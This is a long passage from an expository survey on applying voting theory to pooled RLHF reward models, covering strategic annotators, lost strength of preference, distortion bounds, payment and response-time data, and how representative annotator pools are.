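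Pooled RLHF is close to such a rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when training queries resemble those in use, it gives each person the same average benefit as a system that follows a randomly chosen annotator's choice on each query. Honesty is the best strategy for annotators if they always choose the response they prefer. But if their choices are partly random, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, someone with a mild preference can gain influence by choosing the same side every time.

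This is consistent with the running example, where two annotators make B win by lying about A and C, because the developer uses the scores differently in the two cases. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, the model is given two responses at a time and chooses between them with the fitted probabilities. An annotator who prefers C to A but reports the opposite can then only lose, because the overall effect is the same as making the model choose A over C more often. Ordinary RLHF trains the policy toward the highest-scoring response, so a lie that changes which response scores highest can benefit the annotator.

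*Random dictatorship* chooses one annotator at random and picks that annotator's favorite option. It is strategyproof, because the annotator chosen can only lose by having lied. In the running example, it would pick A 35% of the time, B 39% and C 26%. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, when people may have any preferences, no other lottery is both strategyproof and sure to pick an option if everyone ranks it first.

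Random dictatorship can do badly when a few people care intensely about something and most others slightly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its losses in such cases have no upper limit. But when they tested it on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, it lost only a limited share of the best achievable benefit. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random, though this also happened under RLHF and when maximizing the average benefit.

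### Whether annotators would manipulate

These papers show what strategic annotators could do, but not how often annotators act strategically. A worker paid for each label probably has little to gain from changing a chatbot's politics, and could lose the job if the developer checks the answers. Dai and Fleisig think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic labeling.

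Annotators also lack the knowledge that manipulation requires. In the running example, there are one prompt, three responses and a one-point lead, and the liars know everyone else's ranking. In a large project, an annotator sees only a few of the comparisons and can't predict how the reward model will generalize from them. Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" when there are very many possible responses and each gets a score. They cite research on simpler classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. With 1,000 annotators, about 100 would have to coordinate, which is hard for individuals to arrange but easier for a campaign group or a contractor that supplies many of the labels.

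Ideological annotators can choose the answers that suit their politics without any strategy. They are misreporting if the developer asked them to apply company policy, but not if it asked for their own views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that well-designed payments can encourage honest answers to subjective questions even when the developer has no correct answers to check them against. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for remedies that don't involve payment, and notes that existing methods for weighting workers mostly assume honest reporting.

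The risk is greater when the result affects the people giving feedback. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), research on annotators' incentives typically assumes that annotators are contracted professionals rather than a product's own users. Users who want a chatbot to share their opinions have a motive to mislead the developer, and so do members of the public who vote on its principles.

### Choosing what to give up

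*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. If so, publishing the rule makes manipulation easier, which is a reason to leave it implicit. But Conitzer and colleagues reply that developers often can't keep people ignorant of the rule, just as hiding how a computer works often fails to secure it. The link between reward models and the Borda count is already public, so a determined group could exploit it now. A developer could also announce the rule but keep everyone's rankings secret until the vote is over, so that people who might lie wouldn't have the information they need most.

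Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem give no reason to prefer either implicit or explicit aggregation. Pooled reward models share the imperfections of voting rules, and no voting rule avoids them all. Developers still have to choose which requirement to give up, and the right choice may depend on the question. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count often works well but that key moral decisions may call for majority rule. A developer who pools every comparison in the same way gives up the same requirement on both kinds of question.

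## What is lost when strength of preference is not recorded

All the voting rules discussed so far use only the order in which people rank the responses, not how much they prefer one response to another. This omission can matter even if everyone votes honestly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

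For example, suppose 100 students value two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Let G be the answer that mentions the grant and N the one that doesn't.

| Students | Value of N | Value of G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 with high incomes | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 40 with low incomes | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.70 |

N wins the vote by 60 to 40, although G is worth more than twice as much on average.

### Why another voting rule doesn't help

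With only two options, there is no better rule than majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one more vote break a tie. If a rule treats voters alike, only the number of votes for each option can matter. If it also treats the options alike, an equal split must be a tie. One extra vote must then decide the result, and further votes for the same side can't reverse it.

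The Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery all reduce to majority rule in this case, so they pick N. May's theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. Random dictatorship, for example, picks G 40% of the time and averages 0.48.

The rules differ again when there is a third response. Suppose the 60 students value a response R at 0.2 and the other 40 value it at 0.5. The majority ranks N, G, R and the minority ranks G, R, N, so the Borda totals are 140 for G, 120 for N and 40 for R. G wins because the minority places R between G and N. Maskin would treat that placement as a sign that the minority strongly prefers G to N.

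Siththaranjan and colleagues make this connection exact. A response's Borda count is the share of responses that each person likes less, averaged across people. If the values each person gives the responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that share equals the person's value for the response, so with enough responses the Borda count matches average utility. If most responses fall near the middle of each person's scale, the Borda count gives very high and very low values less weight than average utility does.

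But the students would submit the same rankings if R were only a slightly worse copy of G, like Y′ in the earlier example.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

People don't always choose the response they value more, and they probably make more mistakes when they hardly care. Their mistakes therefore carry some information about strength. Suppose that a student who values G at $u(G)$ and N at $u(N)$ chooses G with probability

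$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(G) - u(N))\big),$$

where $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose the response they value more.

| Consistency $\eta$ | Low-income students choose G | High-income students choose N | G's share of all choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 51% | 58% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 56% | 66% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 62% | 63% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 45% |

G wins when $\eta$ is below about 32, because the high-income students choose nearly at random and their choices partly cancel out. At $\eta = 50$, they are consistent enough for N to win 55% of comparisons. More consistent annotators can thus lead a pooled reward model to a worse result.

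Inferring strength of preference from how often people choose each response also requires that they make more mistakes when the difference matters less. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a response: correcting an obvious spelling error and removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would give the two improvements equal value.

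### Why comparisons don't reveal average utility

Even a developer who knows $\eta$ and has unlimited comparisons can't always work out which response has the higher average utility. Suppose $\eta = 4.6$ and 17 students in 100 value G by 1 more than N, so they choose G 99% of the time. The other 83 value N by 0.09 more than G, so they choose G 40% of the time. The choices split 50–50, although G's average utility is higher by about 0.10.

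Suppose instead that the 17 students strongly prefer N, and the other 83 mildly prefer G. The choices still split 50–50, but N is better on average. Since the developer sees the same data in both cases, no method can reliably pick the better response.

The chance of choosing a response can't rise above 100%, however strongly someone prefers it. At $\eta = 4.6$, a gap of 0.1 in value raises that chance from 50% to 61%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 99%. The second gap is ten times as large but raises the chance only about four times as much. Halpern and colleagues explain that a developer could reliably recover the averages only if the chance rose linearly with the gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for people who never make mistakes.

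The developer also can't measure how much the strength of preference varies between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance in how much more people value one response than another. M-estimators fit a model by minimizing an average loss, as ordinary reward modelling does.

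Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling does rank responses by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each one. Those conditions might hold for small differences in taste or passing lapses of attention, but they don't hold in the grant example, because a student's income affects the value of both answers.

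### Detecting hidden context

A student's income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, and they propose a way to detect it. In *distributional preference learning*, the reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts that people will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

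$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on the same Anthropic judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness as before. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness judgments and 77% for one trained on the harmlessness judgments, but only 53% for a model trained on both. The method thus detected the conflict between the two criteria without data on which criterion each annotator had used.

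A developer can then be cautious and rank responses by the low end of their score range. A second version of the method, which spreads each response's scores over a fixed set of values, scored a jailbroken response above a safe one on 32% of prompts when the researchers ranked by the mean. When they ranked by the first percentile instead, the figure fell to 13%, compared with 25% for the ordinary pooled model. The improvement came from the cautious rule, since the new model did worse than the ordinary one when ranked by the mean. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

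This approach can flag a disputed response for a person to examine. It can't show the developer whether G or N has the higher average utility, because the 60–40 split is compatible with many means and ranges.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

No method always finds the best response, so Gölz and colleagues study how bad the result can be. They measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio introduced earlier. In the grant example, the ratio is 2.1, because G is worth 0.70 on average and N is worth 0.33.

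If people always choose the response they value more, majority rule's distortion has no limit. Suppose 51 people value N at 0.01 and G at 0, while 49 value N at 0 and G at 1. N wins, although G is worth about 96 times as much on average.

Inconsistent choices put a limit on the loss. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses with the same consistency $\eta$, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt. Their results depend on the quantity

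$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, Nash learning has a distortion of exactly $D$. The distortion of the Borda count, and so of RLHF, is at most $D^2$. It is always greater than $D$ and approaches at least $\eta$ as $\eta$ grows, but nobody has pinned down the exact figure.

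| Consistency $\eta$ | Nash learning | Upper limit for the Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A value of 4.6 means people choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. Gölz and colleagues call the resulting guarantee of 2.34 "quite reasonable".

The guarantee for Nash learning holds because its equilibrium policy must win at least half of its comparisons with the best response. Write $U_{\text{Nash}}$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ for their average utilities. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens on either side, which means that the policy's chance of winning is at most

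$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{4}\,U_{\text{Nash}} - \Big(\sigma(\eta) - \frac{1}{2}\Big)U_{\text{best}}.$$

Since this chance is at least one half, $U_{\text{best}}$ can be at most $D$ times $U_{\text{Nash}}$. The proof for the Borda count needs the same kind of inequality twice, so its limit is $D^2$.

No rule can guarantee better than $D$ if each person makes only one comparison. Extending the example with 17 and 83 students shows why. Suppose the 17 value G at 1 and everything else at 0, while the 83 value G at 0 and each of a great many other responses at 0.09. Every pair then splits about evenly, so the comparisons don't distinguish G from the rest, and a rule can find it only by luck. But G's average value is about 2.3 times that of any other response.

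If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate rule might identify G from the pattern in their answers. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower limit still applies to any rule that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to every other response. Such rules include the Borda count and maximal lotteries.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model widens the gap between Nash learning and RLHF. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to other policies equally close to the starting model. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially because of the mismatch that Oko and colleagues studied. In the example that proves this, annotators mostly compare responses with one that the starting model rarely produces. The reward model fits those comparisons closely but misranks two responses that the starting model does produce.

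### What a worst-case limit leaves out

A rule with lower distortion can still do worse in a particular case. In the example with R, N beats both other responses by 60 to 40 if people choose consistently. Nash learning would therefore always give N, with an average utility of 0.33, while the Borda count picks G, with 0.70. A developer would need to know which kinds of disagreement are common before concluding that Nash learning serves users better in practice.

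The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If every student's values were higher by 1, the averages would be 1.33 and 1.70, and G would be only 1.3 times as good as N. The students would make the same choices, and each would lose or gain as much as before.

Dai and Fleisig doubt that developers can apply the usual definition of distortion directly to RLHF, because annotators don't rank every possible response. They suggest asking which features of a response matter most to people. Someone might prefer longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but care much more about avoiding stereotypes. The worst case used to define distortion would then cover every set of feature weights that fits the recorded choices.

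### Asking how much people would pay

Developers could also avoid the problem by collecting better data. If the students honestly rated both answers on a shared scale, G would win by 0.70 to 0.33. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that a rating of five out of five doesn't mean five times as much as a rating of one. They prefer asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another.

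Their main reason is that comparisons don't record how much more one prompt matters than another, even to a single person. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the wording on two others. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, even though the correction might be worth 100 and each wording improvement 0.2. Two people who agree on the better response to every prompt could still prefer different models because they weigh the prompts differently, and no method that uses only comparisons can tell these people apart.

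Training does make such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked its loss on 100 validation examples, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

They collected stated payments from five annotators for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Annotators told them that this took about 6 to 10% longer than choosing a response. Instead of fitting the usual Bradley-Terry loss, the researchers fit the reward differences to the payments $w_i$ by minimizing

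$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

On new pairs, a model trained on the payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone.

In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and training on choices 33%.

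A second test used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. Training on the exact gaps between its scores gave an average score 50% higher than training on its choices. This shows how much a developer could gain from knowing exactly how strong each preference is, which human annotators can't supply.

The results with a normal training run and human payments were less impressive.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
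| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on payments did better where annotators cared most and worse on style, as supporters of this method would expect. But neither model did much better than chance overall, and both lost almost every comparison with GPT-4. Whitfill and Slocum also treat satisfying the developer's preferences as the goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether payments can settle conflicts between people.

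Using payments to measure strength of preference would raise a new problem, because people with more money can offer more. Suppose each of the 60 high-income students would pay $10 to skip the grant information, and each of the 40 low-income students could offer only $12 to keep it. The answer without the information (N) would win by $600 to $480, although the low-income students have far more at stake.

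### Timing the answers

People often decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the time an annotator takes might show how strong their preference is without an extra question. In the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, evidence for one response accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold, and it tends to reach the threshold faster when the options differ more in value.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this model to show that the gap can be recovered on a linear scale from choices and times together. If each choice of the better response counts as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, then with the same consistency as before, a gap of 1 gives an average choice of 0.98 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.23. The average times are 0.107 and 0.246 in the model's units. Dividing average choice by average time gives about 9.2 and 0.92, which preserves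 the tenfold difference between the gaps that the choices alone compress.

This calculation applies to people who share the same values. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes a method that recovers the average preference of an anonymous group whose members disagree. It notes that standard datasets don't yet include response times, though developers could record them with little effort.

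Response time may be a less reliable sign of preference strength in real annotators than in the model. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that it was only a weak sign in its dataset, and adjusting for each annotator's usual speed made little difference. The paper suggests that annotators may skim long texts, which would weaken the link between text length and response time. Asking annotators how strongly they preferred a response helped, but less than using the level of agreement among annotators.

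However, *ResponseRank* uses agreement as a substitute for strength of preference when it examines response times. Agreement measures how many people prefer a response, and the grant example shows that this can differ greatly from how much they care. The finding is therefore good evidence that response times add little to agreement in that dataset, but weaker evidence that they carry no information about strength.

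### Asking each person more than once

With one comparison per person, a group that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views, as Halpern and colleagues note. They describe a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to protect the worst-off would choose the first.

Repeating a question can help reveal how strongly people feel, because half of those who don't care will change their answer the second time, while those with strong views rarely will. Two answers still aren't enough to tell which side has the strong feelings. In the example where 17 students strongly prefer G and 83 mildly prefer N, a third answer makes this visible, because about 22% of students choose G all three times and 18% choose N all three times. This works only if people answer afresh each time rather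 than repeat an answer they remember.

Asking people different questions avoids that difficulty if their preferences follow a simple pattern. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person values a response by a weighted sum of its known features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the average weights. Two comparisons per person, or one that also records strength of preference, can reveal the full range of weights in the population. The paper cautions that estimating the full range takes much more data and that asking about strength isn't easy in practice.

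Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to choose the best of three responses can also reveal almost everything about the population's preferences, under further assumptions about how those preferences vary. In each case, a small change to the questions could let a developer use rules that protect minorities, rather than only maximize an average. None of these results shows that people's preferences about chatbot responses fit the assumptions.

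### Whether strong preferences should count for more

Richer data can also mislead, because people use scales differently. One student might rate a mild annoyance at 0, while another might save 0 for a disaster. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. But suppose the students judge many pairs like G and N, with the same stakes each time. The adjustment would make the high-income students' gaps of 0.05 as large as the low-income students' gaps of 1, and N would win again. As with scores for separate groups, a developer can't remove differences in how people use a scale without removing some real differences in how much they care.

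People may also exaggerate. If every student gave their favourite answer 1 and the other 0, the averages would be 0.60 for N and 0.40 for G, the same as the vote. Only the high-income students would need to exaggerate to produce this result, since the low-income students already use the whole scale. Annotators could also fake response times, since anyone who knew about the method could answer quickly to appear certain.

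A more basic objection is that people shouldn't get extra influence because they feel strongly. In an election, an indifferent person's vote counts as much as a passionate person's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". On gun control, for example, it would favour the side whose supporters felt most strongly.

Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, treat majority rule and respect for strength of preference as equally important principles. They measure how far the Borda count violates the first and how far majority rule violates the second. When the two rules disagree about a pair, the Borda count's violation is the majority's lead divided by the size of the majority. Majority rule's violation is the Borda winner's lead in points divided by the winner's total points.

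In the running example, 13 annotators prefer B to C and 10 prefer C to B, but C has 25 Borda points to B's 24. The Borda count ranks C above B, a loss of 3/13, or 23%, in supporters. Majority rule ranks B above C, a loss of 1/25, or 4%, in Borda points. Between A and B, the losses are 8% for the Borda count and 17% for majority rule, which favours Borda. Nitzan and Nitzan conclude that majority rule loses less overall. However, their measure of strength comes from the rankings, and they acknowledge that the values it assigns to each rank are arbitrary.

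In the grant example, the best argument for G is that low-income students could lose the chance to go to college without it, while the others would lose a moment reading something they don't need. This argument doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. A developer could learn what is at stake by checking who qualifies for the grant and what college costs them, and would have reason to choose G even if those students had never heard of the grant and rated both answers the same.

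## Whom the annotators represent

In the grant example, N won the vote because 60 of the 100 students had high incomes. If the company had asked 45 high-income students and 55 low-income ones, G would have won by 55 to 45, with no change in the voting rule or in what either group wanted.

Whom the developer recruits can make the choice of voting rule irrelevant. With the 23 annotators in the running example, the Borda count picks C, instant runoff picks A and ranked pairs picks B. If the developer recruits two more people who rank B first, C second and A third, all three rules pick B.

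Critics of explicit aggregation can object that a voting rule combines only the preferences of the annotators who voted. If those annotators differ from the public, the result may differ from what the public would choose, and calling it a vote makes it seem more democratic than it is. This objection applies when a developer wants annotators to represent other people, but not when it wants them to apply the developer's own standards.

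### Who labels the data

The best-known descriptions of annotator pools date from 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites OpenAI's report that roughly half of its annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. The Philippines and Bangladesh have less than 4% of the world's population. Anthropic reported that 68% of the people it hired were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white, though its annotators seemed closer to the general population in other respects, such as sex.

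*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets: Anthropic's from 2022, PRISM, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta. PRISM is an academic project designed to record who gave each judgment (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Not in English | Annotators per prompt |
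| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Anthropic's annotators made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's tastes could affect a lot of the data. Meta's annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. About 2,200 of them belong to subsets that Zhang and colleagues balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

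No leading developer seems to have published, in 2025 or 2026, the size or make-up of the annotator pool behind a model in public use. Community Alignment is a dataset for researchers, and the people OpenAI described took part in its 2025 study of the Model Spec.

### What PRISM found

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, which was possible only for those two countries. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each region of the world similar numbers of participants.

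The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in about half as many. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which reanalyses ratings from 1,396 of them, reports 35 countries of residence, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports 38. All participants had to speak English, and Kirk and colleagues say that the sample still leans white, Western and educated.

Each participant held up to six conversations. Two could be about anything, two concerned the participant's values, and two concerned something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

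The ranking of the models changed with the sample. Google's palm-2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants from the United States. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings of the top ten models.

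Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger representative panels tended to choose better than smaller ones. Panels of 100 men tended to choose worse for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the whole sample than representative panels did, but people who weren't white were worse off, which the average for the whole sample didn't show.

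No choice of panel would have satisfied everyone, because American participants chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. The experiment compared finished models, so it doesn't show how much a model would change if it were trained on feedback from a different sample.

Annotators' age may affect model rankings more than the traits that usually get attention. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes the project's data as 174,000 votes on 33 models. A pool in which half the annotators are between 25 and 34 could therefore give a misleading ranking even if balanced in other ways.

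### How well traits predict judgments

Matching an annotator pool to the census helps only if people's traits are related to their judgments. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in the ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limits the figure for traits, because most of the variation was between prompts, and a trait such as age can't explain why nearly everyone finds one prompt worse than another.

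*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern in sexism labels for tweets, where differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation. Yet the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators. At that ratio, if half of white annotators called a tweet sexist, about 85% of Black annotators would. Age made no significant difference here, so a developer can't assume that the trait that matters most for one task will matter for another.

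Demographic traits are a poor guide to how an individual annotator will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual annotators' ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using five datasets with 2,614 annotators. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, and giving it the annotator's identity improved them much more. The traits barely helped with annotators who weren't in the training data. Most of the gain from traits had come from people whose combination of traits was unique, which let the model identify them. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight other datasets in which observable traits also explained only a limited part of the variation between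 annotators.

A weak link between annotators' traits and their judgments is a problem for simulated collective choice, which predicts people's votes from their recorded features. But the make-up of the pool can still decide a vote. Suppose 54% of one group and 44% of another prefer X to Y. Knowing someone's group explains less than 1% of the variation in their choices. Yet X gets 51% of the votes in a pool where 70% of people belong to the first group, and 48% in a population where 40% do. A link this weak rarely changes the winner unless opinion is closely divided.

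### Reweighting a skewed pool

Survey researchers often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. The weight for group $s$ is

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the sample.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 annotators, the group sizes are the same as before, but everyone in group one now favours X and everyone in group two favours Y.

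| | Group one | Group two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours | X | Y |
| Share of the pool | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.57 | 2.00 |
| Weighted votes | 40 | 60 |

The pool picks X by 70 to 30, but Y wins the weighted vote by 60 to 40, as it would in the population. A developer can make the same correction when fitting a reward model by multiplying each comparison's loss term by the annotator's weight.

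Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average, assuming that opinions vary equally within each group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{70(0.571)^2 + 30(2)^2} \approx 70.$$

The developer has paid for 100 annotators but gets the precision of 70. If group two made up 3% of the pool, each of its three members would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall to about 8.

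Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the idea on classifiers for offensive language and hate speech. They simulated a population split equally between people more and less likely to call a tweet offensive, and an annotator pool with twice as many of the less sensitive type. They corrected the imbalance by duplicating labels from the more sensitive type.

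For offensive language, the correction worked almost as well as a representative pool. The classifier's predicted probabilities again matched the share of people who would object to each tweet. Its accuracy at yes-or-no decisions hardly changed, because the skewed pool had barely reduced it. A developer who checked only accuracy might therefore miss the bias, which matters because many voting rules use the share of people on each side. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction helped on tweets that divided people fairly evenly, but not overall.

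The simulation was favourable to reweighting because Eckman and colleagues knew which two types of people differed. A real developer knows annotators' ages and countries, which may have little to do with the disagreement. Crowdworkers in their sixties may also differ from other people in their sixties, in which case giving them extra weight would magnify the difference. Reweighting also can't represent a group that is missing from the pool, such as people who don't speak English in PRISM.

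### People, prompts and assignments

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators doesn't guarantee representative data. A developer also samples prompts, and decides which annotators judge which prompts.

Casper and colleagues warn that annotators' conversations with a model may not resemble users' conversations with it. PRISM shows that this difference can affect how models rank. Zephyr-7b ranked highly when participants discussed controversial subjects but not when they could discuss anything, and claude-2 did the reverse. Women and non-binary participants also discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did. So when annotators write their own prompts, giving a group more weight also gives more weight to the subjects it raises more often.

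Even when the pool of annotators matches the population, the judgments on a topic can overrepresent one group, depending on who judges which prompts. Suppose 40 annotators belong to group one and 60 to group two, exactly as in the population, and they choose which prompts to judge. If all 40 members of group one judge the gun control prompts but only 17 members of group two do, group one supplies 70% of those judgments. Weights based on the whole pool would all equal 1, so they would not correct the imbalance. Assigning prompts at random would prevent it on average.

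Annotators can also choose only among the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model writes only secular answers, comparing them won't reveal this difference in preferences. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, the values expressed in 21 models' English answers matched only 41% of participants' preferences. In most cases, none of a model's four answers to a prompt expressed traditional values.

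They then trained models on PRISM's prompts, with GPT-4o standing in for annotators who held particular values. Training on the original responses hardly moved the models toward those values. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once that reflected different values. Models fine-tuned on these responses beat the original models around 70% to 90% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Adding annotators to the first experiment wouldn't have helped much, because the original responses included few that they wanted.

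### Drawing a panel by lot

Citizens' assemblies offer a way to choose the random or representative panel that Coyne's authority model requires. Organizers usually invite a random sample of households, then draw the members by lot from those who accept, with quotas for traits such as age and region.

Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people, 400 from group one and 600 from group two. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second accept, the developer has 40 volunteers from group one and 12 from group two. A panel of 20 that matches the population needs 8 people from group one and 12 from group two, so the developer selects one in five of the first group's volunteers and all of the second's. As a result, 2% of the people invited from each group serve.

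Quotas can't make the volunteers typical of their groups. Nearly everyone in group two declined, and the 12 who accepted may be more interested in AI or have more free time than those who declined. Still, anyone in the population could have received an invitation, whereas a crowdwork website can supply only people who have signed up.

A small panel can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 60% of the public prefers Y to X and the developer draws 23 people at random, there is about a 16% chance that most of them prefer X.

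### Population-proportional learning

A developer with a representative panel may want the chatbot's answers to reflect how opinion divides, not just the winning side. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that aims to produce each response roughly as often as people rank it first, without knowing who made each comparison.

Comparisons don't reveal first choices exactly, but they do limit them. Anyone who ranks B first prefers B to every other response. The share of people who rank B first therefore can't be larger than the share who prefer B to A, or the share who prefer B to C. For each response $y$, the method takes the smallest such share and makes the response's probability proportional to it:

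$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

In the running example, this comes close to the true division.

| Response | Annotators who rank it first | Upper limit, $u$ | Probability, $\pi$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 35% | 35% | 28% |
| B | 39% | 48% | 38% |
| C | 26% | 43% | 34% |

Every response gets at least 79% of its fair share. With only two responses, each gets exactly its fair share. The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. With 20, no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee every response more than a tenth of its fair share. The method also cannot always choose a Condorcet winner, though a developer can adjust it to favour responses with broad majority support.

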